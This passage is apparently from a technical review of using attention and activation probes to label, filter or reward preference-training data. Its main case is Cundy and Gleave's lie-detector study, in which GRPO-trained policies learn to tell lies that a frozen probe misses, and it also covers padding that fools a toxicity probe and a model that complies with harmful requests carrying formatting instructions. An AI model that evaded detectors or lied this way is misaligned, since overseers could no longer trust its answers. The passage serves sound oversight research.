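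This dispute matters less for P2-DPO, because it changes the image and has the model answer again. If the region had no influence on the answer, erasing it would usually leave the answer unchanged, and the pair would teach the policy little. But the label is correct only if the region is also the right one for the question. In the cup example, the model answers "red" because of the red cup, so the map does explain the answer, but the label is still wrong.

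The altered networks matter more for oversight because they show that training can change a network's attention without changing its predictions, at least in small recurrent networks. A method that rewarded particular attention maps could therefore produce those maps without changing the model's behaviour. P2-DPO puts less pressure on the maps because it rewards answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured LLaVA's attention after training. On TextVQA, the ratio of attention inside the answer box to attention outside it rose from 5.54 to 5.64 on average across layers, a gain of only about 2%. In layer 14, one of the most focused, it rose from 14.74 to 18.72. The main comparison in their paper gives almost exactly the layer 14 figures, so it seems to describe that one layer rather than the average.

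Training therefore didn't draw attention away from the right regions overall. It is less clear whether the maps can still help overseers find wrong answers. Where the ratio was above 14, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1%. But Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy for questions where attention was less focused, so we can't tell from these figures whether focus separates right answers from wrong ones. No independent study appears to have tested whether attention maps stay informative after this kind of training.

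### Attention as a weight on existing labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, give attention a smaller role. Their method, AttentionPO, starts with preference pairs that already have labels, from GPT-4 in one experiment and from a separate reward model in the other. The frozen reference model then compares the two responses without seeing the labels and gives its verdict as a single token, A or B. The attention from that token to each word of the responses, averaged over both orders of presentation, determines how much the word counts in training:

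reward = β · length · Σ attention weight · log[π(token)/π_ref(token)]

The weights in each response add up to one. In a 100-token response, a token with 5% of the attention counts five times as much as it would under ordinary DPO. A bad weight can make training focus on the wrong words, but it can't change which response is labeled as chosen.

On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, AttentionPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate against a version of GPT-4 from 33.6% to 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, DPO scored slightly higher, 54.0% to 52.1%. With a less heavily trained Llama model, DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval and AttentionPO was well ahead on Arena-Hard.

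The weights may not identify the words that make a response good. In that second model, most of the highest-weighted words were ones like "Yes", "True" and "Negative", which resemble verdicts. Attention from the first layer also worked better than attention from the middle layers, although the model has barely begun to process the text at the first layer. Huang and colleagues say they don't assume attention is interpretable.

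### Yes/no questions about a description

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, also reduce hallucinations without human labels, but they use the model's answers instead of its attention. A model that mentions a potted plant in a long description will often answer "No" when asked directly whether there is one. The model writes three responses to each prompt, and Han and colleagues turn the claims in them into yes/no questions for the same model to answer. In any pair of responses, the one with fewer "No" answers becomes the chosen response. GPT-4 writes the questions about attributes and relations, but it doesn't judge the answers.

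Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they checked the signal by hand, on 100 questions per model. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "No", it was right 94% of the time about whether an object was present, 80% about attributes such as colour, and 77% about relations such as position. The signal misses errors that appear in both the description and the short answer. For example, the model may wrongly describe the red cup as being next to the laptop and then confirm this when asked.

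Counting "No" answers also favours descriptions that mention less. A description that names ten objects and gets two "No" answers loses to one that names four and gets one. When Han and colleagues required the chosen response to make at least as many claims as the rejected one, the trained model mentioned 57.8% of the objects in the image instead of 50.2%, but 25.9% of its descriptions contained hallucinations instead of 10.3%.

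Even so, 10.3% is a large improvement on the 36.4% that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored on AMBER before training, and much better than P2-DPO's 26.7% with the same model. However, Han and colleagues used about 46,600 pairs, compared with P2-DPO's 5,446. The improvement was also much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose score fell from 26.6% to 25.2%.

Training also changed the yes/no answers. On AMBER's questions about relations, a "No" from LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 72.0% of the time before training and 54.5% after. Together with the other scores, these figures imply that the model wrongly denied about 16% of true relations before training and about 51% after. AMBER's questions about whether an object is present can't reveal this problem, because the correct answer is always "No". For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the share of true relations denied rose only from about 23% to 30%, and its "No" answers became slightly more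 reliable. An overseer who wanted to keep using the yes/no check would therefore need to retest it on each trained model and include questions whose correct answer is "Yes".

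## A lie detector that helps label preference data

People who compare a model's responses sometimes prefer a false one because they don't notice that it is false, and training on their labels then rewards lying. A probe that detects lies could alert them, but the model might then learn to tell only the lies that the probe misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when each outcome occurs. They call the method Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD). They expect developers to adopt something similar to save money, though they don't present it as the best available form of oversight. They also point out that giving labellers an alarm connected to a probe already amounts to SOLiD.

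### From a probe to preference pairs

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each example contains background facts, a question and two responses, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

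Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to build the lie detector, fitting it on 2,925 and setting its threshold with another 325. The detector is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's middle-layer activations at the end of a response. Its AUC is 0.993. It can catch most lies while wrongly flagging one truthful response in 1,000, but catching more than 99% of lies means wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful responses.

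The detector then scores the responses in 58,500 other examples. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeller, who recognises lies and prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who prefers a lie to the truth. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful response, flagged or not | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

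The rewards determine how often the lie becomes the chosen response in its pair, through the model of preference that DPO also starts from, known as Bradley–Terry:

P(lie chosen) = e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

By this formula, the labels favour an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match their rewards. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used the same rewards in a follow-up and give 12%.)

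The detector affects training only through these labels. Like Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probe, it scores responses once, using the original model's activations, before preference training begins.

### Why undetected lies still pay best

A policy that always tells the truth earns 1 per response. Suppose instead that a policy always lies, without knowing which lies the detector misses, and that the detector catches a share t of them. Its average reward is

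2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a true positive rate of 80%, it is −0.4. Ordinary lying therefore gives the model no advantage with any of the detectors Cundy and Gleave used.

A policy that has learned which lies the detector misses can do better. If it finds such a lie for 40% of questions and tells the truth on the rest, it averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 1 for complete honesty. If it finds one for every question, it earns 2. A more accurate detector makes such lies harder to find, but the best policy under these rewards is still to lie wherever the detector won't notice.

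Having experts check responses at random can be cheaper than using the detector. By the same arithmetic, lying would no longer raise a model's expected reward once experts checked more than a third of responses, which is 40,000 expert labels for 120,000 responses. With a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses, SOLiD would need about 54,600 expert labels, because half of the responses in DolusChat are lies and most of them go to an expert.

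SOLiD has the advantage when lies are rarer. Suppose 10% of responses are lies and developers fit a rougher detector on only 300 examples. Cundy and Gleave estimate that this detector would catch 80% of lies with 5% false alarms. SOLiD would need about 18,000 expert labels, including those used to find lies for training the detector. This assumes that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector.

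### The same labels with GRPO and DPO

To test whether policies learn this, Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's threshold, and so its true positive rate, while keeping everything else the same. They fine-tuned the original model on the chosen responses to produce the reference model, then trained that model further with either GRPO or DPO. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' answers to new questions were deceptive, and its judgments matched Cundy and Gleave's own in 91 of 100 cases.

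With GRPO, the policy was mostly honest when the detector used in training was more sensitive. When the detector's true positive rate was below roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the policy's responses were lies, and the detector missed nearly all of them. With DPO, fewer than 25% of responses were lies at realistic true positive rates, and the share rose only gradually as the detector became less sensitive.

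Cundy and Gleave looked more closely at three policies, using the same 100 questions for each. The third column below follows from the labelling formula.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector catches | Labels that favour the lie | Policy's responses that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, 62% of the labels favour the truth but the policy lies almost every time, so it must have learned to produce the particular kind of lie that the labellers reward, rather than just copying their overall preference. The DPO policy's rate of lying is closer to the share of labels that favour lies. Cundy and Gleave see this as a sign that DPO learns the general preference but mostly can't tailor responses to the detector.

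The original model lied in about 22% of its responses, so the 15% and 8% in the table are improvements, but a rate of "under 25%" may not be.

### Why sampling new responses matters

GRPO and DPO used the same questions, responses and labels, so the difference in results must come from how each method uses that data. DPO learns from one truthful and one deceptive response to each question. The two responses differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate what made the detector miss the lie.

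GRPO needs a score for responses that nobody has labelled, so Cundy and Gleave trained a *reward model*. This is another copy of the language model that learns from the labelled pairs to predict how labellers would value a response. During GRPO, the policy writes eight responses to a question and the reward model scores them all. If one is a kind of lie that the detector tends to miss, it may score higher than the honest responses, and the update then makes the policy more likely to produce it. Training repeats this over 150,000 responses, so small differences in score can gradually lead the policy to a style of lying that is rare in the dataset.

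For this to work, the reward model has to recognise undetected lies, and a better detector leaves fewer examples of them to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, the detector misses about 23,400 at a true positive rate of 60%, but only 5,850 at 90% and 585 at 99%.

Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by training a second reward model directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1, which let it learn from fewer examples, as a more powerful reward model might. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was around 60%, 35% at a rate of 88%, and almost none at a rate close to 100%. With this reward model, GRPO needed a more sensitive detector to produce honest policies. A detector that works for one reward model may therefore fail with another that learns faster from the same labels.

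The number of examples may not fully explain the result. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model identified rose from 35% to 55%, but the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement could cause this jump on its own. GRPO might amplify a small advantage once the policy has found it, but they didn't isolate the mechanism.

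### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty can keep a policy honest if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty's strength, β, with two detectors. With one detector, which had a true positive rate of about 70%, around 90% of the policy's responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying became less common as β increased. Changing β had much less effect with the other detector, which had a true positive rate of about 90%. DPO policies trained with a detector of similar sensitivity to the 90% one lied in fewer than 10% of responses at every value of β.

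The formula for the best policy under reward plus penalty helps explain why the detector matters. With a perfect reward model, an undetected lie scores 1 more than the truth. Suppose the reference model gives the truth 90% of the time and an undetected lie 1% of the time. At β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the lie relative to the truth by 7.4, so the truth remains about 12 times as likely. At β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, it multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so the lie becomes about 245 times as likely.

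At β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore too weak to keep the policy honest if the reward model identifies exactly which lies go undetected. Something else must explain the honest policies at high true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn to reward them. Training may also have stopped before the policy found such lies.

This makes the result less secure than it looks. The incentive to lie remains, and training could find it with a better reward model or a longer search. A penalty strong enough to prevent lying even with a better reward model would also limit everything else that training can teach. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties (lower values of β), so they doubt that a strong one is practical for the most advanced models.

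### How a frozen detector was evaded

The detector was a frozen labeller that used the original model's activations, and Cundy and Gleave used that model's activations again when they tested the finished policies. The policy therefore couldn't evade the detector by changing its own activations. Instead, it changed its text in ways that made the original model's activations look less like those of a lie.

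As with any frozen labeller, the detector's mistakes stayed in the data, where each missed lie had a 73% chance of being the chosen response. The reward model generalised from these labels to responses that weren't in the dataset, and training then pushed the policy towards the responses that the reward model scored highest. The detector's mistakes therefore spread even though nobody used it again after the labelling. The verified truths and lies used to fit the detector were its outside check, but they couldn't prevent this because they covered only the lies in the original dataset.

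In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained policy's own activations, for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They found about the same rate of undetected lies as with the original detector. This suggests that the old detector missed the lies because of their content, not because the policy's activations had changed. But they otherwise trained the new probe in the same way as the old one, so it also had no labelled examples of the policy's new lies. A probe fitted on such examples might do better.

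### Lowering the threshold after training

The detector remained of some use to overseers. For the GRPO policy that lied in 93% of its responses, Cundy and Gleave compared the detector's scores for the policy's responses with its scores for truthful and deceptive responses in the dataset. Almost all of the policy's responses scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above the truthful responses. The policy had learned to stay under the threshold but not to look completely honest, perhaps because a lie just below the threshold earned the same reward of 2 as one far below it.

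An overseer could therefore lower the threshold and catch many of these lies, but would also get more false alarms. Whether this is useful depends on how often the policy lies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at a lower threshold the detector catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of truthful responses. Out of 100 responses from a policy that lies 93% of the time, the detector would flag about 56 lies and one truthful response. Out of 100 from a policy that lies 15% of the time, it would flag 9 lies and 17 truthful responses, so most of the alarms would be false. Cundy and Gleave expect this problem with their DPO policy, whose responses also had raised scores even though 85% were truthful.

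Choosing the new threshold would require fresh labels for the trained policy's responses, and those labels would also show directly whether the policy lies most of the time. The lower threshold would then be most useful for finding other responses to check.

Using the lower threshold to label data for another round of training would be riskier. It would raise the true positive rate on the lies found so far, but an undetected lie would still earn more reward than the truth, so the policy could learn to tell lies that score even lower on the detector. Cundy and Gleave didn't test a second round.

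### How far the results carry over

Cundy and Gleave make four recommendations for anyone who trains with a lie detector:

- use one that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data;
- prefer algorithms such as DPO that don't explore new responses;
- keep a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest reference model;
- watch for evasion with a separate monitor that played no part in the labelling.

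They are cautious about how widely the results apply. They used one dataset, and its training and test examples came from the same distribution. A fixed formula stood in for the labellers, whereas real labellers disagree, make mistakes and care whether an answer is useful. The trained models had at most eight billion parameters and had already learned to be fairly honest. DolusChat is also easier than many real cases because the facts in the prompt always show which response is the lie. In their summary of the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads the text would outperform a probe on DolusChat.

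The follow-up extended the experiments to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. At a true positive rate of 99%, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Cundy and Gleave had worried that larger models would be better at exploiting the detector's gaps, and at true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models did prefer undetected lies more strongly. But larger models also lied less before training, at rates ranging from around 80% for the smallest to below 20% for the largest. Part of the improvement with size therefore comes from this lower starting rate. There was also only one run at 405 billion parameters.

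The follow-up also suggests that the 2025 figures understate how much some policies lie. When Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions, the measured rate of lying rose from 57.5% to 74.0% for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 70% detector. A person reviewed the 33 responses that GPT-4o classified differently under the two sets of instructions and agreed with the stricter set on 28. Even so, 74% is lower than the 85% or more that Cundy and Gleave found with similar detectors, and lying generally rose less steeply in the follow-up as the detector became less sensitive. The follow-up controlled the KL divergence differently and trained the reward model for half as long, so the point at which a policy starts lying probably depends on such details, and a fixed rule of 90% can't guarantee honesty.

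Reaching 90% can also require a threshold that flags many truthful responses. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the detector on DolusChat, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of the dataset's truthful responses with a Llama model and 1.9% with a Qwen model. Detectors fitted on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14% with Llama, and those fitted on parts of one of these datasets flagged between 43% and 67% with Qwen. At 43%, about 25,000 truthful responses in a dataset of DolusChat's size would go to experts unnecessarily.

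Developers could avoid that expense by rejecting every flagged response without asking an expert. Cundy and Gleave call this SOLiD-Defer. In their early results it worked about as well as SOLiD at true positive rates of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, mainly because of one policy. They suspected that the wrongly flagged truthful responses had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this increase, even with a detector that wrongly flagged about half of truthful responses. SOLiD-Defer may therefore perform much like ordinary SOLiD, at least when the detector misses very few lies.

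A detector might also catch 90% of lies in one dataset by tracking something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth or deception on data where true answers were less likely than false ones, broke a formatting instruction, or contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Every probe failed at least one of these tests. A policy trained on labels from such a probe could get more reward by changing whatever the probe tracks, without becoming more honest. More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on about 163,000 transcripts of 28 kinds and found that larger training sets improved the detection of hidden sabotage, but it used the probes to monitor models, not to label training data.

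The fourth recommendation, a separate monitor, works only if that monitor misses different lies from the first detector. In the follow-up, the researchers had Llama models write deceptive responses, most of them after an explicit instruction to deceive, and compared the results with and without that instruction. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. At its usual threshold, however, it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle and some differed little from the truthful responses. But these are the lies that a separate monitor most needs to catch, and a second probe fitted mainly on instructed lies could easily miss them too.

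## Probes that choose, filter or relabel preference pairs

In SOLiD, the lie detector only determines who labels a response. A probe can also choose the preferred response, remove labels that came from another source, or reverse them.

### Choosing among five replies

Wehner and Fritz used their toxicity probe on layer 20 of Gemma-3-1B to pick the least and most toxic of five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a version of the model without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version is rarely toxic. In a second run, they averaged the scores of ten probes, each fitted on a different 500 examples. They then trained the policy with DPO on 70% of the pairs.

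The trained policies replied to 100 new toxic comments. The table includes the comparison run, in which a text classifier labelled the pairs.

| Source of labels | Toxic replies | AUC, labelling probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23% | | | |
| Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
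| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier's labels reduced toxicity slightly more than the probe labels did, but the same classifier also graded the final replies, which favours the policy trained on its labels. Surprisingly, probes detected toxicity better after the policy was trained on probe labels. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this is because DPO trains the policy to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, so using pairs chosen by a probe encourages it to keep the features that the probe reads.

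This explanation is incomplete, because the probe's scores never enter the DPO loss. Whichever labeller chose the pairs, the policy receives them in the same form and has to distinguish more toxic text from less toxic text. Pairs chosen by a probe may differ more along the features that probes use, but Wehner and Fritz didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that training on the classifier's labels leaves mostly replies that the classifier only just labels as toxic, which would be harder for any probe to detect.

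The comparison also rests on only 11 to 15 toxic replies, if the AUCs come from the same 100 replies as the toxicity rates. With 11 toxic replies, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.09, which is more than the gap between 0.866 and 0.938. The choice of test comments is less likely to explain the gap between 0.770 and 0.992, but the comparison used a single seed, so another training run might have given a different result.

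### Training through the probe

In their second method, Wehner and Fritz put the probe's score into the loss. They fine-tuned the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added a penalty:

loss = −log p(text) + λ · s

Here s is the probe's estimate that the activations are toxic, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The method is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

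The two methods change the policy in different ways. A logistic probe computes s = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and w is the probe's direction. If the probe reads the current policy, the score depends on the policy's weights θ twice, through the text y that the policy writes and through the activations it computes for that text. The gradient of the average score therefore has two terms:

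∇E[s] = E[s · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(h(y))]

The first term changes how likely the policy is to write each text. The second changes the activations for a given text, and the chain rule shows how:

∇s(h(y)) = s(1 − s) · w · ∂h/∂θ

Lowering the score this way pushes the activations directly against w, even if every word stays the same.

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO treat the score as a plain number and use only the first term. DPO uses the score only to decide which response is the chosen one. If m is the margin inside the DPO loss, the gradient is

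∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

and w doesn't appear in it. The fine-tuning penalty, by contrast, uses only the second term, because the text is a fixed comment from the dataset. The policy can't lower the score by writing something politer. It can only change how it represents a comment that is toxic either way, while the rest of the loss trains it to predict that comment. Any improvement in its own replies has to come indirectly.

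The results fit this account, though the effects are small:

| Fine-tuning | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The model was toxic in 22% of replies before fine-tuning, so the penalty prevented only a small part of the increase. Even that is uncertain, since another run without the penalty reached 40%. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 didn't reliably reduce toxicity, which ranged from 32% to 42% with ten probes combined in three different ways. One possible reason is that the factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when the probe's score is, so a larger λ then has little effect.

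The probes used in training lost some accuracy, but newly fitted probes were about as accurate as they were without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz conclude that the model still represents toxicity, but in slightly different directions. They also think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores together without changing their order, so resetting the threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

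Even if no gradient passes through the probe, the policy can still move towards text that the probe misjudges, as it did under GRPO with the lie detector. For example, padding can lower the score from a probe that averages activations over a whole reply. Suppose that each of 20 insulting tokens adds +2 to the probe's sum, and 60 polite tokens at −1 follow. The average falls from 2 to −0.25 and the estimated toxicity from 88% to 44%, although the insult remains. DPO can reinforce this padding only if it appears among the five sampled replies. If the probe scores new replies throughout training, the policy can keep refining the padding. Activations can also drift as a side effect of training, as they may have done in the run on the text classifier's labels.

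### Held-out, retrained and multiple probes

A held-out probe is a useful check only if it can fail separately from the probes used in training. Wehner and Fritz compared the directions of their ten probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.25, which they interpret as diversity, but in a space of over a thousand dimensions this still implies that the probe directions share a sizeable component.

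Suppose each probe consists of one common direction plus independent noise. The common direction then makes up 25% of each probe's squared length, and about 77% of the squared length of an average of ten probes. Averaging should therefore give more reliable labels. But a penalty on the average would push mainly against the common direction, which a held-out probe of the same kind also relies on. All the probes learned from the same text classifier, so they also share its mistakes.

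Wehner and Fritz conclude that developers rarely need several probes if they can fit a new one after training. One exception in their results is the policy trained on the classifier's labels, for which the new probes did worse than the old ones (0.770 against 0.866). The new probes may have had too few toxic replies to learn from, since a policy that is toxic 11% of the time produces only about 55 toxic replies in 500, compared with 115 before training.

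In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) worries more about refitting a probe repeatedly during training than about fitting a new one afterwards. If developers refit the probe every 100 steps, for example, the policy can't evade it just by avoiding one fixed direction, and Nanda expects training to produce representations that are hard to probe at all. If developers train against a frozen probe instead, Nanda thinks a new probe would probably still work afterwards. Both are intuitions that Nanda says researchers need to test.

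### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Preferences are harder to label than toxicity because people disagree about them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) fitted a probe on 500 labelled preference pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. The aim is to adapt a model to a group of people who can't afford to label a large dataset.

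On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probes agreed with the human label 57% to 62% of the time, while the human labellers agreed with one another only about 63% of the time. With DPO, models trained on the 50,000 probe labels beat models trained directly on the 500 human labels in four of five cases. This advantage disappeared once the models trained directly on human labels had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them.

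DPO suffered from the probe's errors. When Qwen3-0.6B trained on probe labels competed with the same model trained on all 50,000 human labels, it won 17% of comparisons and lost 63%. *Label smoothing* reduced the damage. It replaces the usual DPO loss with

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

where ε is the share of labels assumed to be wrong. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin m. With ε = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the policy prefers the chosen response with a probability of only 60%, which is close to this probe's actual accuracy of 58%. At that setting, the model won 25% of comparisons and lost 33%.

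Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, as the method most tolerant of noisy labels. Their data give reason to doubt this, because in all ten comparisons on two other datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, models trained by IPO on random labels won more often than those trained on probe labels. A good result against human labels is therefore weak evidence that IPO was learning from the probe.

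Their probes use activations from a fixed model, so the labels don't change during training. Scoring 50,000 pairs in advance adds about 70% to training time. To avoid this, they suggest labelling each pair during training, using activations already computed for the update. No gradient would pass through the probe, but each update could change how it labels the next pair, and its mistakes could begin to reinforce themselves.

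They also found that ordinary alignment can weaken a signal that nobody trained against. On PRISM, a set of preferences from people in many countries, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses were clearly separated in a pretrained Llama model but much closer or no longer distinct in the aligned version. On the standard datasets, alignment moved the averages further apart.

### Finding the pairs behind an unwanted behaviour

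Researchers can also use probes to look for errors in labels that came from outside the model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the request on its own but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". It behaved similarly with other harmful requests that included formatting instructions.

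The DPO data held 378,000 pairs. A pool of 20 language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and a random other response the rejected one.

Goodfire's probe is a direction in activation space rather than a fitted classifier. The researchers found 150 harmful requests that the DPO model complied with but the earlier model, from just before DPO, refused. The DPO model complied only when the request included a formatting instruction. The researchers then ran both models' responses through the earlier model. For each request, they subtracted its average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful response, and they averaged the resulting vectors to get the probe. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests too, but only when they included formatting instructions.

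The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how closely each one matched the probe. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen response, then measured the cosine similarity between the difference and the probe. A high score means the label pushes the policy towards the unwanted behaviour. In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused.

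They then retrained the earlier model on edited data and tested it on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%. They also used a variant of the probe to identify the four worst of the 20 source models, and removing all pairs with responses from those models cut harmful responses by 84%.

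With 30,000 pairs, the probe beat both a ranking by GPT-5-mini and one based on the gradients of the training loss. With 3,000 pairs, the smallest edit, both alternatives did better than the probe. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 with the gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, the researchers tried 8,000 prompts with and without formatting instructions, sampled 100 responses from each of two models, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses.

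Filtering didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, but swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. According to the main text, filtering didn't increase refusals of harmless requests, but the appendix reports a slight increase with both methods. The increase may come from pairs like one of the top-ranked ones, where the request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and swapping the labels teaches the model to refuse.

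Swapping is riskier than filtering when the ranking is wrong. Suppose 24,000 of the 30,000 flagged pairs are mislabelled. Filtering removes all 30,000. Swapping corrects 24,000 labels but introduces 6,000 errors, all of which push the model towards refusing. Swapping still corrects more labels than it makes wrong if over half of the flagged pairs are mislabelled, which fits its larger effect here.

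### Errors that a filter leaves behind

Filtering once puts little optimization pressure on a probe, because the scores are fixed before training begins and no update rewards the policy for looking harmless to the probe. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five replies adds somewhat more pressure. If scores are normally distributed, that reply scores on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The selection is limited to those five replies, whereas using the probe as a reward makes the policy search for low-scoring replies throughout training.

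A filter can distort the data through the examples it misses. Suppose a dataset contains 8,000 crude examples of a behaviour and 2,000 subtle ones, and a probe catches 90% of the crude examples but only 10% of the subtle ones. Filtering leaves 800 crude and 1,800 subtle examples, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 69%. The filtered data would look almost clean if checked with the same probe. An overseer would need a different detector, or people reading a random sample, to find the remaining examples.

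Probes can also remove the wrong things. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) targeted formatting habits, such as bold text or emojis, one at a time, trying to stop DPO from teaching them to a Llama model. Filters based on linear probes also reduced other habits, because the probes had picked up heavy formatting in general. Filters based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many narrower features, were more selective but reduced formatting less overall.

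The behaviour may also come from data that the filter does not cover. The same study used Dolci, the preference data for the newer OLMo 3. Ai2 (2026) confirms that some labels in Dolci favour compliance with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues found a cluster of odd fan-fiction requests in this data and removed matching examples, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They also found a much larger cluster in the data from an earlier training stage, and suggest that related examples in the remaining pairs amplified what the model had already learned.

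In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours by filtering the data, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that a probe, a language model or a gradient method ranked highest generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% didn't make the model say it less. When they deleted every bold marker from the data, the model still used bold in as many answers as before.

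The methods did work in a control test on a mix of 6,000 harmless examples and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Training on the risky examples makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. Rosser and Lee removed the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked highest, but 1,417 of these were harmless, so 1,417 risky ones stayed in. Harmful answers still fell from 18.7% to 2.7%, compared with 13.9% after random removal. When a language model picked the examples instead, it missed only 163 risky ones, and the rate fell to zero.

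Rosser and Lee think that earlier training gave the model most of the seven behaviours as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. Their runs used a small sample of the data and updated only a small set of added weights, so full training might give different results. The clear exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce and coding problems alone didn't produce. Goodfire's 63% also concerns refusal, so it may be little evidence of how well probes can filter out other behaviours.

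## Probe scores as the reward for correcting false claims

A probe is under more optimization pressure as a reward than as a filter. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, uses probes as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to withdraw or correct false claims in its own long answers. The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR).

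### From a claim to a reward

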